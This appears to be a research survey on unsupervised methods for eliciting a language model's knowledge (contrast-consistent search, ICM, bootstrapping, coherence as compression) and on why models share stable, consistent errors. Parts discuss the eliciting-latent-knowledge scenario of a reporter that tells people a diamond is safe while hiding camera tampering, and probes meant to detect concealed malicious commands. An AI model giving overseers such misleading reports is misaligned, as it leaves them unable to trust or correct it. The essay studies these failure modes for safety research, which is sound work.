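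One question described a pregnant woman being tested for Lyme disease. Llama 3 8B changed its answer when the options were reordered. The instruction-tuned version chose tetracycline every time, despite its known risks in pregnancy. An ordinary benchmark would record the same mistake for both models.

Many errors on Med-HALT, which tests medical knowledge, looked like guesses. For the largest model in each of six families, the answer changed under at least one variation on 31–61% of questions. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, the figure was only 17–23%, and most errors were stable.

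The method could explain part of this contrast. Ganesh and colleagues shuffled the answer options on Med-HALT, which disrupts any habit of favoring a particular position, but they only reordered the worked examples on TruthfulQA, which is probably a milder change. Their 16 models were also fairly old and small, from GPT-J to Llama 3. Still, one would expect stable errors on a benchmark of popular myths.

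They also compared the averages of four common detection scores between a model's correct and incorrect answers, and between its stable and unstable answers. On TruthfulQA, the scores tracked consistency much better than correctness. Across the 16 models, all four differed between stable and unstable answers, but none differed significantly between correct and incorrect ones. Because these are averages, a detector could be somewhat more useful on individual questions.

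### Where repeated errors come from

Tan and colleagues leave the causes of self-consistent errors open, but other work points to several, of which imitation is the best known. If most pretraining texts on a question give the same wrong answer, that answer is a good prediction. Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans built TruthfulQA to measure this effect, using questions on subjects where a false belief is common.

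Ordinary mistakes in the training text do less damage because they vary. If one author misremembers a date as 1847 and another as 1874, the model is unlikely to learn either error in place of the correct date. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) argues that training filters out such errors because the model cannot predict them from the question, but that errors that follow a coherent pattern are as learnable as the truth. A popular misconception is similarly easy to learn because the people who hold it all make the same mistake.

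Flawed reasoning can also make a model repeat an error, even without any false claim in the training data. Suppose a car drives to a town at 30 kilometers per hour and returns at 60. Its average speed for the trip is 40, because the slow leg takes twice as long, but averaging the two speeds gives 45. A model that tends to take this shortcut will get 45 on most attempts, perhaps with different wording each time. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) drew 200 samples for each of 128 problems from the MATH benchmark and examined the problems on which the most frequent answer was wrong. Depending on the model, that answer made up 65–87% of the wrong responses. On AIME, it made up 20–63%.

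In multiple-choice tests, the options can lead a model to an error. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) keeps each question and its correct answer fixed and varies the fame of the wrong options, measured by visits to their Wikipedia pages. Accuracy changed a great deal with the fame of the wrong options. On one question, DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose Marguerite of Valois over the correct but less famous Marie de' Medici. Such an error may disappear when the model answers without options, so a multiple-choice benchmark can make a model seem more firmly mistaken than it is.

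### How self-training could strengthen a misconception

When a model trains on its own majority answers, a popular misconception could reinforce itself. The numbers below are invented.

1. People repeat a false claim more often than they correct it. After pretraining, the model gives the false answer 55% of the time, the true answer 30% of the time, and something else 15% of the time.
2. The model votes. With 64 samples, the false answer wins more than 98% of the time and becomes the pseudo-label.
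3. Every response that repeats the false answer earns a reward of 1. Under GRPO it has an advantage of about +0.90, while all other responses, including the correct ones, have about −1.11. The update makes the false answer more likely.
4. The updated model votes again. The false answer now has a larger lead, so it wins again and training pushes it up further.
5. Eventually all samples agree, so this question provides no further training signal, and the false answer stays.

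Experiments give good support for the first two steps, that models hold stable misconceptions and that votes select the wrong answers that a model gives most often. The third step follows from how the reward works. Any claim about the effect over many rounds is an inference, because training on other questions changes the same parameters and could weaken or strengthen the misconception. No published experiment appears to have followed a popular misconception through repeated rounds of self-training. The main experiments with majority-vote reward have used mathematics and science problems, where few wrong answers are popular beliefs.

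The nearest evidence concerns errors in close votes. *RESTRAIN* (2025) reports that after a small Qwen model was trained on math problems without gold labels, the probability that its majority answer was right fell almost linearly as the majority shrank. A method like TTRL therefore often receives a wrong signal when the vote is close. A training method can guard against this by giving less weight to close votes, but that would not help with a popular misconception, because the majority behind it is large.

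### Why ICM did well on TruthfulQA

ICM did well on TruthfulQA, which suggests that unsupervised methods do not necessarily absorb popular errors. Wen and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on ICM's labels, and it judged 90.9% of the benchmark's claims correctly, compared with 92.0% after training on gold labels. Contrast-consistent search reached only 63.0%. They also had GPT-4o label each claim by majority vote over ten samples, and a Llama model trained on those labels reached 81.9%.

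ICM was also fairly robust to wrong initial labels. When Wen and colleagues made all of them wrong, the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter model fell only moderately. But even with ordinary initial labels, this smaller model did somewhat worse than its gold-label counterpart, so the good result may depend on how much the model learned in pretraining.

A plausible explanation is that pretrained models have learned the corrections along with the myths. Many online articles list common misconceptions and explain what is wrong with them. A myth can therefore be likely to appear in text and still be recognizable as the sort of claim that people call false.

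The question format then matters a great deal. Ganesh and colleagues chose among the options by comparing how probable the model found each one as text, which favors familiar claims. The six models in their main results scored only 20–39% on TruthfulQA. ICM instead has the model judge whether a claim is true or false, and if the labels so far mark myths as false, the model can continue the pattern. The models also differ in size and age, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that a model may consistently make an error in one format and still give the right answer in another.

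Two things limit what ICM's success on TruthfulQA shows. First, TruthfulQA could only include misconceptions that its creators had recognized, and those tend to have well-known corrections. If almost nobody has noticed that a belief is false, the training text will contain few corrections for the model to learn from. Second, TruthfulQA had been public for years when Llama 3 appeared, so the model may have seen its questions in pretraining. Wen and colleagues could not rule this out because they had no access to Llama's training text.

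### Whether different models make the same mistakes

Models from different companies may share misconceptions with one another as well as with people, because their training texts overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared answers from over 350 models. On one public leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On another, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

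Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, agreed on errors more often. More accurate models also agreed on errors more often, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for these similarities. Better models may make fewer random errors, so that their remaining errors are mostly on questions with a plausible wrong answer, but the study does not establish the cause.

Tan and colleagues report a lower figure, but they measured overlap differently. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where the smaller Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. That percentage includes questions that Llama got right, whereas Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong. If a second model is wrong on a fifth of the first model's errors and gives the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, the overlap is 12%. Tan and colleagues also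 used open-ended questions and required every sample to match, both of which reduce the overlap further.

One might expect a model from another family to be a better check. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this with 15 open models that judged the same claims. If two models accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and the correlation between their errors is $\rho$, the share of false claims that both accept is

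$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\, s_1 s_2$$

where $s_i = \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$ is the standard deviation of model $i$'s errors. The first term is the overlap that would occur by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. If both models accept 20% of false claims and the correlation is 0.36, they share 9.8% of them. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. But if the second model is also a little less accurate and accepts 25% of false claims, the figure goes back up to 9.5%.

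The measured effect was about as small. Gorbett and colleagues read each model's judgments with probes of its activations. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

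Checking for logical consistency exposes only some of these shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues paired each false claim with a true opposite, such as "61 is larger than 72" with "61 is smaller than 72". A model contradicts itself if it accepts both claims, but not if it accepts only the false one. After Gorbett and colleagues corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, the models did not both contradict themselves for 22% to 70% of their shared errors.

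A vote among several models is therefore less effective than the number of models suggests. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Some of this agreement may be automatic, since a model that fails alone always agrees with itself. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

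*Learning to Trust the Crowd* (Kallem, 2026) reports similar comparisons, including one on TruthfulQA, for three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. On questions that offered both a plausible falsehood and a noncommittal answer such as "I don't know", the majority chose the falsehood 36.4% of the time and the best single model 33.7%. The test set had only 200 TruthfulQA questions, so the difference is about five questions at most and could easily be chance. The paper also describes drawing 1,000 questions from TruthfulQA, which has only 817, so its figures need some caution.

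The wider results from both studies put that difference in context.

| Test | Average model | Majority vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombian law, 15 models | 74.6% | 84.3% | 90.5% |
| TruthfulQA, 3 models | 35.2% | 42.3% | 45.1% |
| Grade-school math, 3 models | 49.0% | 57.8% | 62.5% |
| Science questions, 3 models | 32.5% | 38.7% | 41.8% |
| Everyday situations, 3 models | 63.4% | 70.1% | 73.2% |

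In every row, the majority vote scored higher than the average model and lower than the best one. Voting gained almost ten percentage points over the average model, so it would be useful to someone who did not know which model was best, although Manrique and colleagues conclude from these data that it does not help. The vote did not do unusually badly on TruthfulQA, where its gap to the best model was the smallest in the table. These results are evidence that models share errors, but they do not show that popular misconceptions are especially harmful to a vote.

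Denisov-Blanch and colleagues obtained a more negative result with five open models, on yes-or-no questions about facts, common sense, expert knowledge and future events. They tried five ways of combining 125 votes per question, including weighting by the models' stated confidence, but none consistently beat a single sample. On the MATH benchmark, when several models failed on the same problem, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time.

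Some of this agreement has nothing to do with knowledge. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also showed models strings of random characters and asked them to choose A, B, C or D. No answer was right, yet some pairs of models agreed well above chance, scoring up to 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Similar habits in choosing letters could inflate agreement on multiple-choice tests, though they would not explain a shared wrong answer to an open-ended math problem.

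Agreement on a supposed error can also mean that the answer key is wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models' answers to more than 12,000 test questions and found seven questions on which at least 36 models gave the same "wrong" answer. In six of the seven, the official answer was mistaken or more than one option was correct. Such cases are rare, and most questions that all the models missed had a sound answer key. But a count of consistent falsehoods based on a benchmark's labels will still include some true answers.

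## Why a consistent labeling need not be the true one

An unsupervised method may fail to find the right answers even if a model's activations distinguish them from wrong ones. These methods look for a consistent set of answers, but a set can be consistent without being true. One politician's opinions, for example, may never contradict each other even though some are false. Several sets of answers can therefore fit the criterion equally well, and more data of the same kind will not separate them. Statisticians call this an identification problem. If a method selects a set other than the true one, the result is spurious coherence. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which did worse than ICM in the experiments described earlier, uses a criterion simple enough to show the problem exactly.

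### How contrast-consistent search works

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduces Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), a method for judging whether a statement is true from a language model's activations instead of its output. A model that imitates human text may write a popular falsehood even if its activations mark the claim as false. The activations for a text are a list of numbers, or equivalently a point in a space with many dimensions. If true and false statements tend to lie on opposite sides of some plane in that space, a simple probe can tell them apart. Training a probe normally requires statements already correctly labeled as true or false, but CCS instead uses the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

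1. Turn each yes-or-no question $q_i$ into a contrast pair, which is one text that answers "Yes" ($x_i^+$) and one that answers "No" ($x_i^-$).
2. Run the language model on both texts and record the activations at the last token.
3. Subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. Without this step, the easiest difference to find would be the last word.
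4. Train a probe that turns each adjusted activation $\tilde\phi(x)$ into a number between 0 and 1, $p(x) = \sigma(\theta^T \tilde\phi(x) + b)$. Here $\theta$ is a direction in the space, $b$ is an offset, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The language model itself does not change.
5. Average $p(x_i^+)$ and $1 - p(x_i^-)$, and answer "Yes" if the result is above 0.5.

Training chooses $\theta$ and $b$ to make the sum of two losses as small as possible, averaged over the questions:

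$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \big[\,p(x_i^+) - (1 - p(x_i^-))\,\big]^2$$

$$L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{\,p(x_i^+),\; p(x_i^-)\,\}^2$$

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe can meet this condition by giving 0.5 to all texts without distinguishing between them, so the confidence loss penalizes the probe unless one of the two probabilities is close to zero. The confidence loss would not work alone either, because a probe could minimize it by giving zero to every text.

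Neither loss specifies which end of the scale means "true". Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways and kept the higher accuracy, which uses a little information from the gold labels to choose the direction. They also outline a way to choose it without labels, using statements joined by "and".

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, which covered subjects such as the sentiment of reviews, the topics of articles and common sense. They left one model out of the average because it had been trained on nine of the datasets. For the other five, CCS had an average accuracy of 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and correcting for any bias toward one answer, and 83.7% for a probe trained on gold labels.

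Starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions lowered the direct accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. Correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the unusual prompt may simply have confused the model. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that CCS can find knowledge that a model's answers conceal.

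### Any yes-or-no feature reaches the minimum

CCS depends on the idea that few features other than truth would satisfy its two losses. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) gives a short proof that every yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy both perfectly.

1. Both losses are squares, so neither can be below zero. A probe with a total loss of zero is therefore as good as any probe can be.
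2. Let $h$ be any rule that assigns 1 or 0 to each question, and take a probe with $p(x_i^+) = h(q_i)$ and $p(x_i^-) = 1 - h(q_i)$.
3. The consistency loss is $[\,h(q_i) - (1 - (1 - h(q_i)))\,]^2 = [\,h(q_i) - h(q_i)\,]^2 = 0$.
4. Since $h(q_i)$ is either 0 or 1, one of $h(q_i)$ and $1 - h(q_i)$ must be 0. The smaller of the two is therefore 0, and so is the confidence loss.
5. The probe's answer is the average of $h(q_i)$ and $1 - (1 - h(q_i))$, which is just $h(q_i)$. The probe has the best possible loss and answers every question according to the rule $h$.

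An example with four questions shows what this allows. The table gives the probability each probe assigns to the "Yes" text, and the "No" text gets the rest.

| Rule behind the answers | Are cats mammals? | Is 7 + 5 = 13? | Is Paris the capital of France? | Is the Sun smaller than the Earth? | Accuracy | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| The truth with every answer flipped | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0% | 0 |
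| "Yes" if the question mentions an animal | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 75% | 0 |
| "Yes" if the question contains a digit | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 25% | 0 |
| "Yes" to everything | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 0 |
| The truth with 90% confidence | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 100% | 0.01 |

There are 16 ways to answer four yes-or-no questions, and all 16 reach a loss of zero. Burns and colleagues handled the flipped row by scoring each probe both ways, but this does not help with the animal rule, which is neither the truth nor its reverse. The last row has the highest CCS loss even though all its answers are right, because confidence lowers the loss whether or not the answers are right.

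A second theorem covers probes that fall short of a perfect loss, as real ones do. Suppose a probe gives 0.9 to a "Yes" text and 0.2 to the matching "No" text. Replacing each number by one minus itself gives 0.1 and 0.8, which reverses the answer. The consistency loss is 0.01 both before and after. The original confidence loss falls from 0.04 to 0.01 because it rewards probabilities near 0 but not those near 1. Farquhar and colleagues corrected this by squaring the smallest of $p(x_i^+)$, $p(x_i^-)$, $1 - p(x_i^+)$ and $1 - p(x_i^-)$, which makes the confidence loss 0.01 in both cases. With this correction, reversing the answers to any selection of questions in this way leaves the total loss unchanged.

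The theorems show only that such probes exist as mathematical functions, not that CCS will learn them or that a probe of the simple form in step 4 can express them all. Step 3, for example, rules out "yes to everything". After the subtraction, the "Yes" activations average zero and so do the "No" activations, so the average of $\theta^T\tilde\phi(x) + b$ is $b$ in both groups. Answering yes to everything would require this expression to be positive for every "Yes" text and negative for every "No" text, which is impossible if the averages are equal. If there are more texts than dimensions, a simple probe can't express most arbitrary rules either. It can still express any feature that the model represents as a direction in its activations, and language models represent a great many features this way.

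### Salience decides which feature wins

If the loss does not choose among these features, something else must. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, define a salient feature as a direction along which the activations vary a great deal, and show why CCS favors such directions. Let $X$ be the position of a "Yes" text along some direction and $Y$ the position of the matching "No" text. Both average zero after step 3, so the variance of the difference is

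$$\text{Var}(X - Y) = E[X^2] + E[Y^2] - 2E[XY]$$

The first two terms are large when the texts lie far from the middle, where a probe gives confident answers. The last term adds to the total when $X$ and $Y$ have opposite signs, as consistency requires. A direction with high variance therefore tends to have a low CCS loss, whatever it represents.

A method that ignores consistency and looks only for variance should then do about as well. Principal component analysis (PCA) is such a method, since it finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. Burns and colleagues applied it to the differences between the two texts of each pair, and it reached 70.1% accuracy, about one percentage point below CCS. Farquhar and colleagues also found that CCS and PCA gave the same answer to individual questions more often than independent methods of the same accuracy would. The consistency loss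 seems to contribute little, and most of the success probably comes from comparing two texts that differ in little except their truth.

A feature that both texts in a pair share can also mislead the probe, which is less obvious because a word like "banana" at the end of both should cancel out when they are compared. Laurito and colleagues attribute this to models also representing combinations of features. Suppose half of the pairs end in "banana" and the rest in "shed". The feature "this text says *positive* and ends in *banana*, or says *negative* and ends in *shed*" is true of exactly one text in every pair. It is therefore as consistent as truth, and a probe that follows it sorts the questions by their last word.

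### Early experiments with planted distractions

Farquhar and colleagues ran this experiment in 2023, mainly on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. The task was to classify movie reviews as positive or negative. They added "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the other half, then trained 50 probes with each method from different random starting points. CCS and PCA classified the reviews well without the extra words, but their accuracy fell to chance, 50%, with them. PCA sorted the prompts by the added word instead, and so did many of the CCS probes, some with perfect accuracy. A probe trained on the correct labels still worked, so the model's activations still contained the information about the reviews.

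In a more natural version, the prompt introduced a character called Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and gave a randomly chosen opinion of each review as Alice's. The unsupervised probes mostly learned Alice's opinion. One mention was enough to produce this result in Chinchilla and the smaller T5, but a version of T5 trained to follow instructions needed several. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may only have detected whether the final label repeated the word attributed to Alice.

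A third prompt left the opinion implicit. In its worked examples, Alice sorted texts by topic but mislabeled those about companies because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes predicted the wrong answer Alice would have given, although they did well on other topics. PCA still gave mostly correct answers. Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce this result on three other models.

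They did reproduce the effect of random words, and partly reproduced the effect of Alice's stated opinion. The figures below are for Mistral-7B, a model with seven billion parameters.

| Accuracy on movie reviews | CCS | PCA | Probe trained on gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words added | 53% | 51% | 94% |
| Random words added, with correction | 77% | 81% | – |
| Alice's opinion added | 56% | 68% | 85% |
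| Alice's opinion added, with correction | 77% | 69% | – |

The correction in the table is their own proposal. It groups pairs with similar activations and carries out step 3 separately within each group. The grouping uses the average of the activations for the two texts in a pair. A word that both texts share affects this average, while the difference in truth between them should cancel out. Even without the correction, only a few of the CCS probes for Mistral-7B learned Alice's opinion. Most performed at chance for some other reason.

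The wording of the question also mattered without a planted distraction. Farquhar and colleagues found that accuracy on TruthfulQA improved when they added a request for literal interpretation and a warning against common myths to the prompt. When Laurito and colleagues used the same wording with a different set of true and false claims, PCA's accuracy rose from 66% to 79%, and their correction made no difference. A probe trained on gold labels scored 81% with either wording, so the information was available in both cases. The warning does clarify which standard of correctness applies, but a method that read a model's knowledge directly should not depend on it.

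### Stress tests in 2026

By 2026, prompting methods such as bootstrapping had largely replaced CCS as the strongest unsupervised way to label data. Canavan and colleagues tested both old and new methods on datasets with complications they expect in real use. The prompting methods were a plain question, a prompt with randomly labeled examples, and bootstrapping. The probes included CCS, PCA and a probe trained with gold labels on the easy task of comparing two numbers. The researchers also tested ensembles and combinations of these methods. Most experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, and the model had to answer without written reasoning.

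**Salient distractions.** Canavan and colleagues used a task in which each item had a GSM8K problem with one correct and one incorrect solution, and the goal was to pick the correct one. They added an irrelevant mark to one of the two solutions, chosen at random.

| What they added | Effect on the accuracy of most methods |
|---|---|
| A remark that a professor had given the same answer | Fell by more than 10 percentage points |
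| Extra exclamation points, question marks and periods | Stayed within 5 points |
| Past or future tense in place of the present | Stayed within 2 points |

They suggest that the professor's agreement is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense. That is plausible, but they infer the salience from the drop in accuracy, so salience cannot also explain the drop. Predicting which features will cause trouble would require a separate measure of salience, such as the variance that Laurito and colleagues describe. The professor's agreement also differs from the other two marks because a professor's answer is good evidence in ordinary text. The model had no information showing that this professor was right only half of the time.

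The next two datasets had no planted features. LIAR contains statements from a fact-checking website. Its labels for factual accuracy and political leaning are uncorrelated. When the question in the prompt was whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers matched the political labels better than the accuracy labels, as they should. When the question was whether the statement was factually correct, the answers still matched the political labels better for every method except ensembles of PCA probes.

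Civil Comments consists of comments from news sites, some toxic and some sexually explicit. When the prompt asked about explicit content, nearly all the methods gave answers that matched the toxicity labels about as well as the explicit-content labels, or better. The exception this time was bootstrapping, so no method avoided both errors. The prompts named the wanted concept plainly, so clearer instructions may not be enough to solve the problem.

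A training set for detecting rare misconduct will contain few or no harmful examples. In theory, CCS should have trouble with such a set. If every claim in the set is false, the "No" text is always true, so the correct labeling is "no to everything". Step 3 rules out that labeling for the same reason that it rules out "yes to everything".

The experiments only partly support this. When all the GSM8K solutions in the training set were correct, CCS and PCA did much worse than with a balanced set. When all were incorrect, they did at least as well as with the balanced set, which surprised Canavan and colleagues. Perhaps incorrect solutions differ more in how wrong they look, so enough variation remains along the direction of truth.

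A more realistic test used sequences of ten computer commands. Some sequences carried out a harmless task, and others secretly downloaded and ran a malicious file. The score again measures how well a method ranks random pairs, each with one safe and one malicious sequence, and guessing scores 0.5. With training sets that were 99% or 100% safe, only one method scored above 0.75. It was the probe trained on comparing numbers, which was not trained on the commands at all. It scored 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model but only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter model.

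Imbalance was not the only cause. In a shorter account of the same work, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues say that scores were already low with equal numbers of safe and malicious sequences, and they blame salient features such as text length. The data also contain an accidental clue, because a weaker model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones. A method could therefore score above chance by detecting the weaker model's commands, and may be worse at detecting malice than its score suggests.

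**Questions without a factual answer.** A good method should be uncertain when there is nothing to be certain about. Canavan and colleagues mixed GSM8K solutions with political claims about what ought to be done, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. Ideally, correct solutions would get high scores, incorrect ones low scores, and political claims scores in between. To measure this, they calculated how much of the variation in all the scores came from differences among the math scores:

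$$\text{relative confidence} = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\text{Var}(G)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\text{Var}(G) + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{Var}(P) + \tfrac{1}{4}(\mu_G - \mu_P)^2}$$

$G$ stands for the math scores, $P$ for the political scores, and $\mu$ for the average of each. If half the math scores are +1 and half are −1, and every political claim scores 0, the result is 100%. If the political scores are also split evenly between +1 and −1, the result is 50%. If a method only separates the two subjects, with math scores close to +1 and political scores close to −1, the result is almost 0%.

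All the unsupervised methods stayed below 60%, even though some of them ranked the math solutions well. CCS had mostly learned to tell math from politics. Bootstrapping judged the math well but treated the political claims as ordinary facts and marked every liberal answer as correct. Bootstrapping's failure is more worrying because its output looks just like a confident set of factual judgments.

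### When the wanted concept is not salient

The sun-poem test also shows that a consistent labeling need not be the correct one. Wen and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems, then kept only pairs in which exactly one poem mentioned the sun. That poem was the correct choice, but the instructions asked only which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing.

The intended labels were consistent, since exactly one poem in each pair satisfied the rule. They might even have scored well on mutual predictability, because a model could infer the pattern from enough labeled pairs. But ICM extends its labels with the model's own guesses, which follow the model's usual standards for a good poem. No method could have found the rule without being given it, so the failure reflects a limit on elicitation without labels more than a defect in ICM.

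Wen and colleagues argue that mutual predictability answers the criticism from Farquhar and colleagues that many features are consistent, and it partly does. An arbitrary rule reaches a perfect CCS loss, but a pretrained model could not predict most arbitrary labels from one another, so they would score badly in ICM. On Alpaca, ICM improves on CCS from 53.0% to 68.0%. But labels that follow political leaning are also easy to predict from one another. Canavan and colleagues did not run ICM, so it has not been tested directly on LIAR, but bootstrapping, a related method that takes less compute, produced labels that followed political leaning.

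Wen and colleagues also made label sets that were exactly as accurate as ICM's but had their errors in random places. The models learned substantially less from these labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding of correctness better. If so, ICM's errors occur where the model's concept of correctness differs from the intended one, and those errors are consistent with one another.

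### What a person would believe

Some consistent but false labelings are harder to rule out than those that track random words or political leaning. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI system that protects a diamond in a vault. One part of the system predicts what the camera will show after each possible series of actions, and people approve the actions whose predicted video looks good. Some series of actions could let a thief take the diamond while the camera still shows it. To predict that video correctly, the system must in some sense have inferred that someone will tamper with the camera, and the problem is how to get it to report this.

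The obvious approach is to train a question-answering component, called the reporter, on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues point out that two very different reporters would have the same training loss. The "direct translator" translates what the system has worked out about the vault into human terms. The "human simulator" works out what a person would believe after watching the video. In simple cases a careful person is right, so both give the same answers. When the tampering is too subtle for people to notice, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone and the human simulator reports that it is safe. If people made any mistakes in the training answers, the human simulator would even have the lower loss, because it would reproduce those mistakes.

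That argument is about training with human labels, which CCS was developed partly to avoid, but dropping the labels does not rule out the human simulator. A person who has watched the false video believes that the diamond is in the vault, that it is not missing, and that no thief has it. These beliefs are consistent with one another, so a feature that tracks them would pass the negation test in CCS. It would also pass stricter tests, such as agreement across rewordings or correct handling of "and" and "or". Farquhar and colleagues therefore expect stricter consistency rules to exclude oddities like the banana feature but not the beliefs of a simulated person.

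Farquhar and colleagues also discuss a reply from Burns, who expects a model to contain only a few features that resemble truth, so that one could list them all and pick out the model's own knowledge. They think there would be many, because a model that predicts text from the internet benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Even if there are only a few, picking out the model's knowledge requires a property other than consistency, which all the candidates share. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* mention one idea for making this choice. A human simulator has to do much the same computation as a model that predicts human behavior, so one might recognize it by comparing the two.

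All of this is still largely theoretical. Christiano and colleagues deliberately look for worst cases and count a strategy as a failure if a bad outcome is even possible. The experiments with Alice are suggestive, but a simple check for matching words could explain the clearest of them. Ordinary benchmarks can't resolve the question, because people already know the answers. Even on TruthfulQA, where popular belief and truth diverge, ICM could have got its good result by finding what a well-informed person believes.

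### How often truth wins in practice

Defenders of unsupervised methods can accept the theorems and reply that truth is usually salient. Burns and colleagues offer good evidence for this on their datasets. PCA worked only because the direction of greatest variance was closely related to truth. CCS sometimes did well after training on a single contrast pair, which suggests that the direction is easy to find. CCS also transferred between tasks, and probes trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% across the datasets, slightly more than probes trained and tested on the same dataset. Probes that relied on a quirk of product reviews would not have transferred this well.

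The distractions in the early experiments were also extreme. Farquhar and colleagues concede that no real dataset would end its prompts in "Banana" or "Shed", and the Alice prompt nearly instructs the model to copy Alice. Even these distractions did not change the result for some models. On a topic-sorting task, for example, PCA still found the right answer in Chinchilla's activations, because the answer was a more prominent feature than the added word. Laurito and colleagues found generally weaker effects than Farquhar and colleagues had. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that their mixture of math and politics is unrealistic too, and they did not test methods that fine-tune the model, such as the full version of ICM.

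This reply is weaker against LIAR and Civil Comments, which consist of real comments with nothing added. LIAR has a different weakness as a test of salience, because an 8-billion-parameter model often can't know whether a short political claim is accurate, and this lack of knowledge probably explains some of the failure. But an unsupervised method is most useful on questions that people cannot answer, and the model will often know little about them too, while a text's political leaning or tone will still be easy to detect.

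The benchmarks on which truth was the salient feature were also not a random sample of tasks. Researchers need gold labels to measure accuracy, so they usually choose questions with clear answers, often with true and false answers in equal numbers. Canavan and colleagues give the example of searching for AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. Nobody would have labels for that task, so a method that had picked up the wrong feature could keep giving consistent, confident answers until something went badly wrong.

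## Coherence as compression: what the theory guarantees and where it stops

The truth is only one of many consistent sets of answers, so consistency alone cannot explain why these methods find it as often as they do. A pretrained model gives some complete sets of answers a higher probability than others. In a January 2026 paper, later revised for *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, Qiu and colleagues argue that debate, bootstrapping and ICM all look for a set with a high probability, and that they often find the true answers because pretraining has made those answers probable as a group.

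### Coherence in bits

Suppose a model answers the questions $s_1, \dots, s_K$ with $a_1, \dots, a_K$, and call the whole set of answers $\pi$. Its coherence is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to all the answers together:

$$\chi(\pi) = \sum_{n=1}^{K} \log_2 P(a_n \mid s_n, a_1, \dots, a_{n-1}) = \log_2 P(a_1, \dots, a_K)$$

To compute it, we ask the model the questions in turn, keep each question and its answer in the prompt, and add up the log-probabilities of the answers. The total should not depend on the order of the questions, as it wouldn't for an ideal Bayesian reasoner. A language model's total does vary somewhat with the order, and nobody has a bound on the error.

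Coherence is never above zero, and its negative is a description length. An efficient code uses $-\log_2 p$ bits for a message of probability $p$, so $-\chi(\pi)$ is the number of bits it takes to send the whole set of answers to someone who has the same model. Sets that follow a pattern the model has learned take fewer bits. For example, a hundred yes-or-no answers take about 7 bits if the model assigns each one a probability of 0.95 given the earlier ones, but 100 bits if it assigns each a probability of 0.5.

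Qiu and colleagues illustrate the definition with two questions about sauces. The table gives the probability of each pair of answers.

| | Mayo on burgers | Mustard on burgers | Other on burgers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayo on fries | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Ketchup on fries | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| Other on fries | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |

Mayo on both has a coherence of $\log_2 0.3 = -1.74$. Mustard with ketchup has $\log_2 0.175 = -2.51$, so it takes 0.77 bits more to describe. But mayo is the least popular choice for either food, at 30% against 35% for each alternative, so a model that picked the most probable answer to each question separately would never choose mayo.

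The same table shows that the most coherent set of answers need not be the most accurate, even when the prior is exactly right. If we guess a random diner's habits, mayo on both is most likely to get both answers right (30%, against 17.5% for mustard with ketchup). But on average it gets only 30% of individual answers right, while mustard with ketchup gets 35%. The two differ because the most coherent set is the one most likely to be entirely right, while the theory measures accuracy answer by answer.

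### How the known methods search for it

A hundred yes-or-no questions have $2^{100}$ possible sets of answers, far too many to score. Qiu and colleagues use Gibbs sampling instead, a standard technique from statistics:

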